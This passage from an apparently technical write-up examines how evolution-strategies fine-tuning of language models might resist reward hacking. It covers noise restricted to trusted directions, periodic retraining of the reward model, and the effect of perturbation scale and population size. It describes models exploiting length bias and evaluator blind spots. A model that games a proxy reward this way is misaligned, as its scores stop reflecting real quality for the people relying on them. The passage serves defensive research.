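The method needs gradients for the supervised stage and for every RL update. ES could keep the supervised stage and then restrict its noise to the trusted directions by using E = UB, where the columns of U span those directions and B is a random matrix with K rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and K = 10, this reduces the number of random values from 16.8 million to about 41,000, which would also make the updates much more accurate.

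This exact version is untested, but ESSA does something similar by searching only over the strengths of directions learned in supervised training. Its results on HelpSteer2 don't show whether the restriction prevents reward hacking. Either method could still exploit a length bias if the supervised examples taught the model to write longer answers.

### Retraining the reward model

In experiments by Ono and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy on new outputs fell towards 50%, which is chance, as Dr.GRPO changed the language model. Retraining the reward model on newly collected comparisons of current outputs corrects its errors on the kinds of outputs the language model now produces.

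The new comparisons must come from a source that can recognise the errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. If an AI judge with a length bias labels the new outputs, retraining will reinforce that bias.

In ES, each candidate is a different model and the whole population changes at every iteration, so labelling answers from every candidate would quickly become impractical. It is also unnecessary, because the candidates are random samples from one neighbourhood of weights. Pairs of answers from randomly chosen candidates would train the reward model on the kind of differences it has to score. The unperturbed model alone would be less suitable because, with greedy decoding, it gives only one answer per prompt, which leaves nothing to compare.

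These labels would stay useful for some time. The random walk takes about N(σ/α)² iterations to move the weights as far as a single perturbation does, or 120 iterations with the Countdown settings of Qiu and colleagues. This estimate is rough, because a small but useful change in the weights can affect the outputs more than a larger random one.

Suppose an experimenter retrains the reward model every 100 iterations in a run of 500, with 5,000 new pairs each time. The four updates would take 20,000 judgements. Changing the reward model between iterations wouldn't disrupt the ES update, which only compares candidates within an iteration. But rewards from before and after each change wouldn't be comparable, so the experimenter would need a separate judge to track progress.

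### Perturbation scale and population size

A larger σ makes differences between candidates easier to distinguish from random error, and it can smooth away exploits that work only in a narrow region of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* supports the first benefit. In training on Sudoku, σ = 0.001 worked much better than 0.0001 or 0.00025, even though the smaller values produced more candidates that beat their parent. Candidates' relative scores at small and large σ were mostly positively correlated, so the larger perturbations still revealed useful directions.

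That experiment used a reliable checker, so it doesn't show that a larger σ prevents reward hacking. In Qiu and colleagues' conciseness experiment, neither σ = 0.001 nor σ = 0.0015 led to hacking, so we can't tell whether the larger value offered more protection.

A larger population N helps against random error and forgetting, but it also makes the update follow a systematic bias more accurately.

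Averaging over the population limits the influence of one overrated candidate. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* tested an update that moved only towards the best of 30 candidates, with the step scaled to the usual length. The model still improved, but less than with the full ES update. A similar comparison with a learned reward would show whether averaging also reduces reward hacking.

The smallest workable population depends partly on how finely the reward distinguishes candidates. Cho and Han point out that earlier work trained successfully with a single mirrored pair when the reward was a continuous loss, whereas Qiu and colleagues used about 30 candidates with right-or-wrong rewards. Reward models give continuous scores, so ties would be rare and a small population might be enough to raise the proxy reward.

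None of the studies discussed here varies σ or N while training against a learned reward and measuring gold reward, so the case for using either as a defence against reward hacking is still theoretical.
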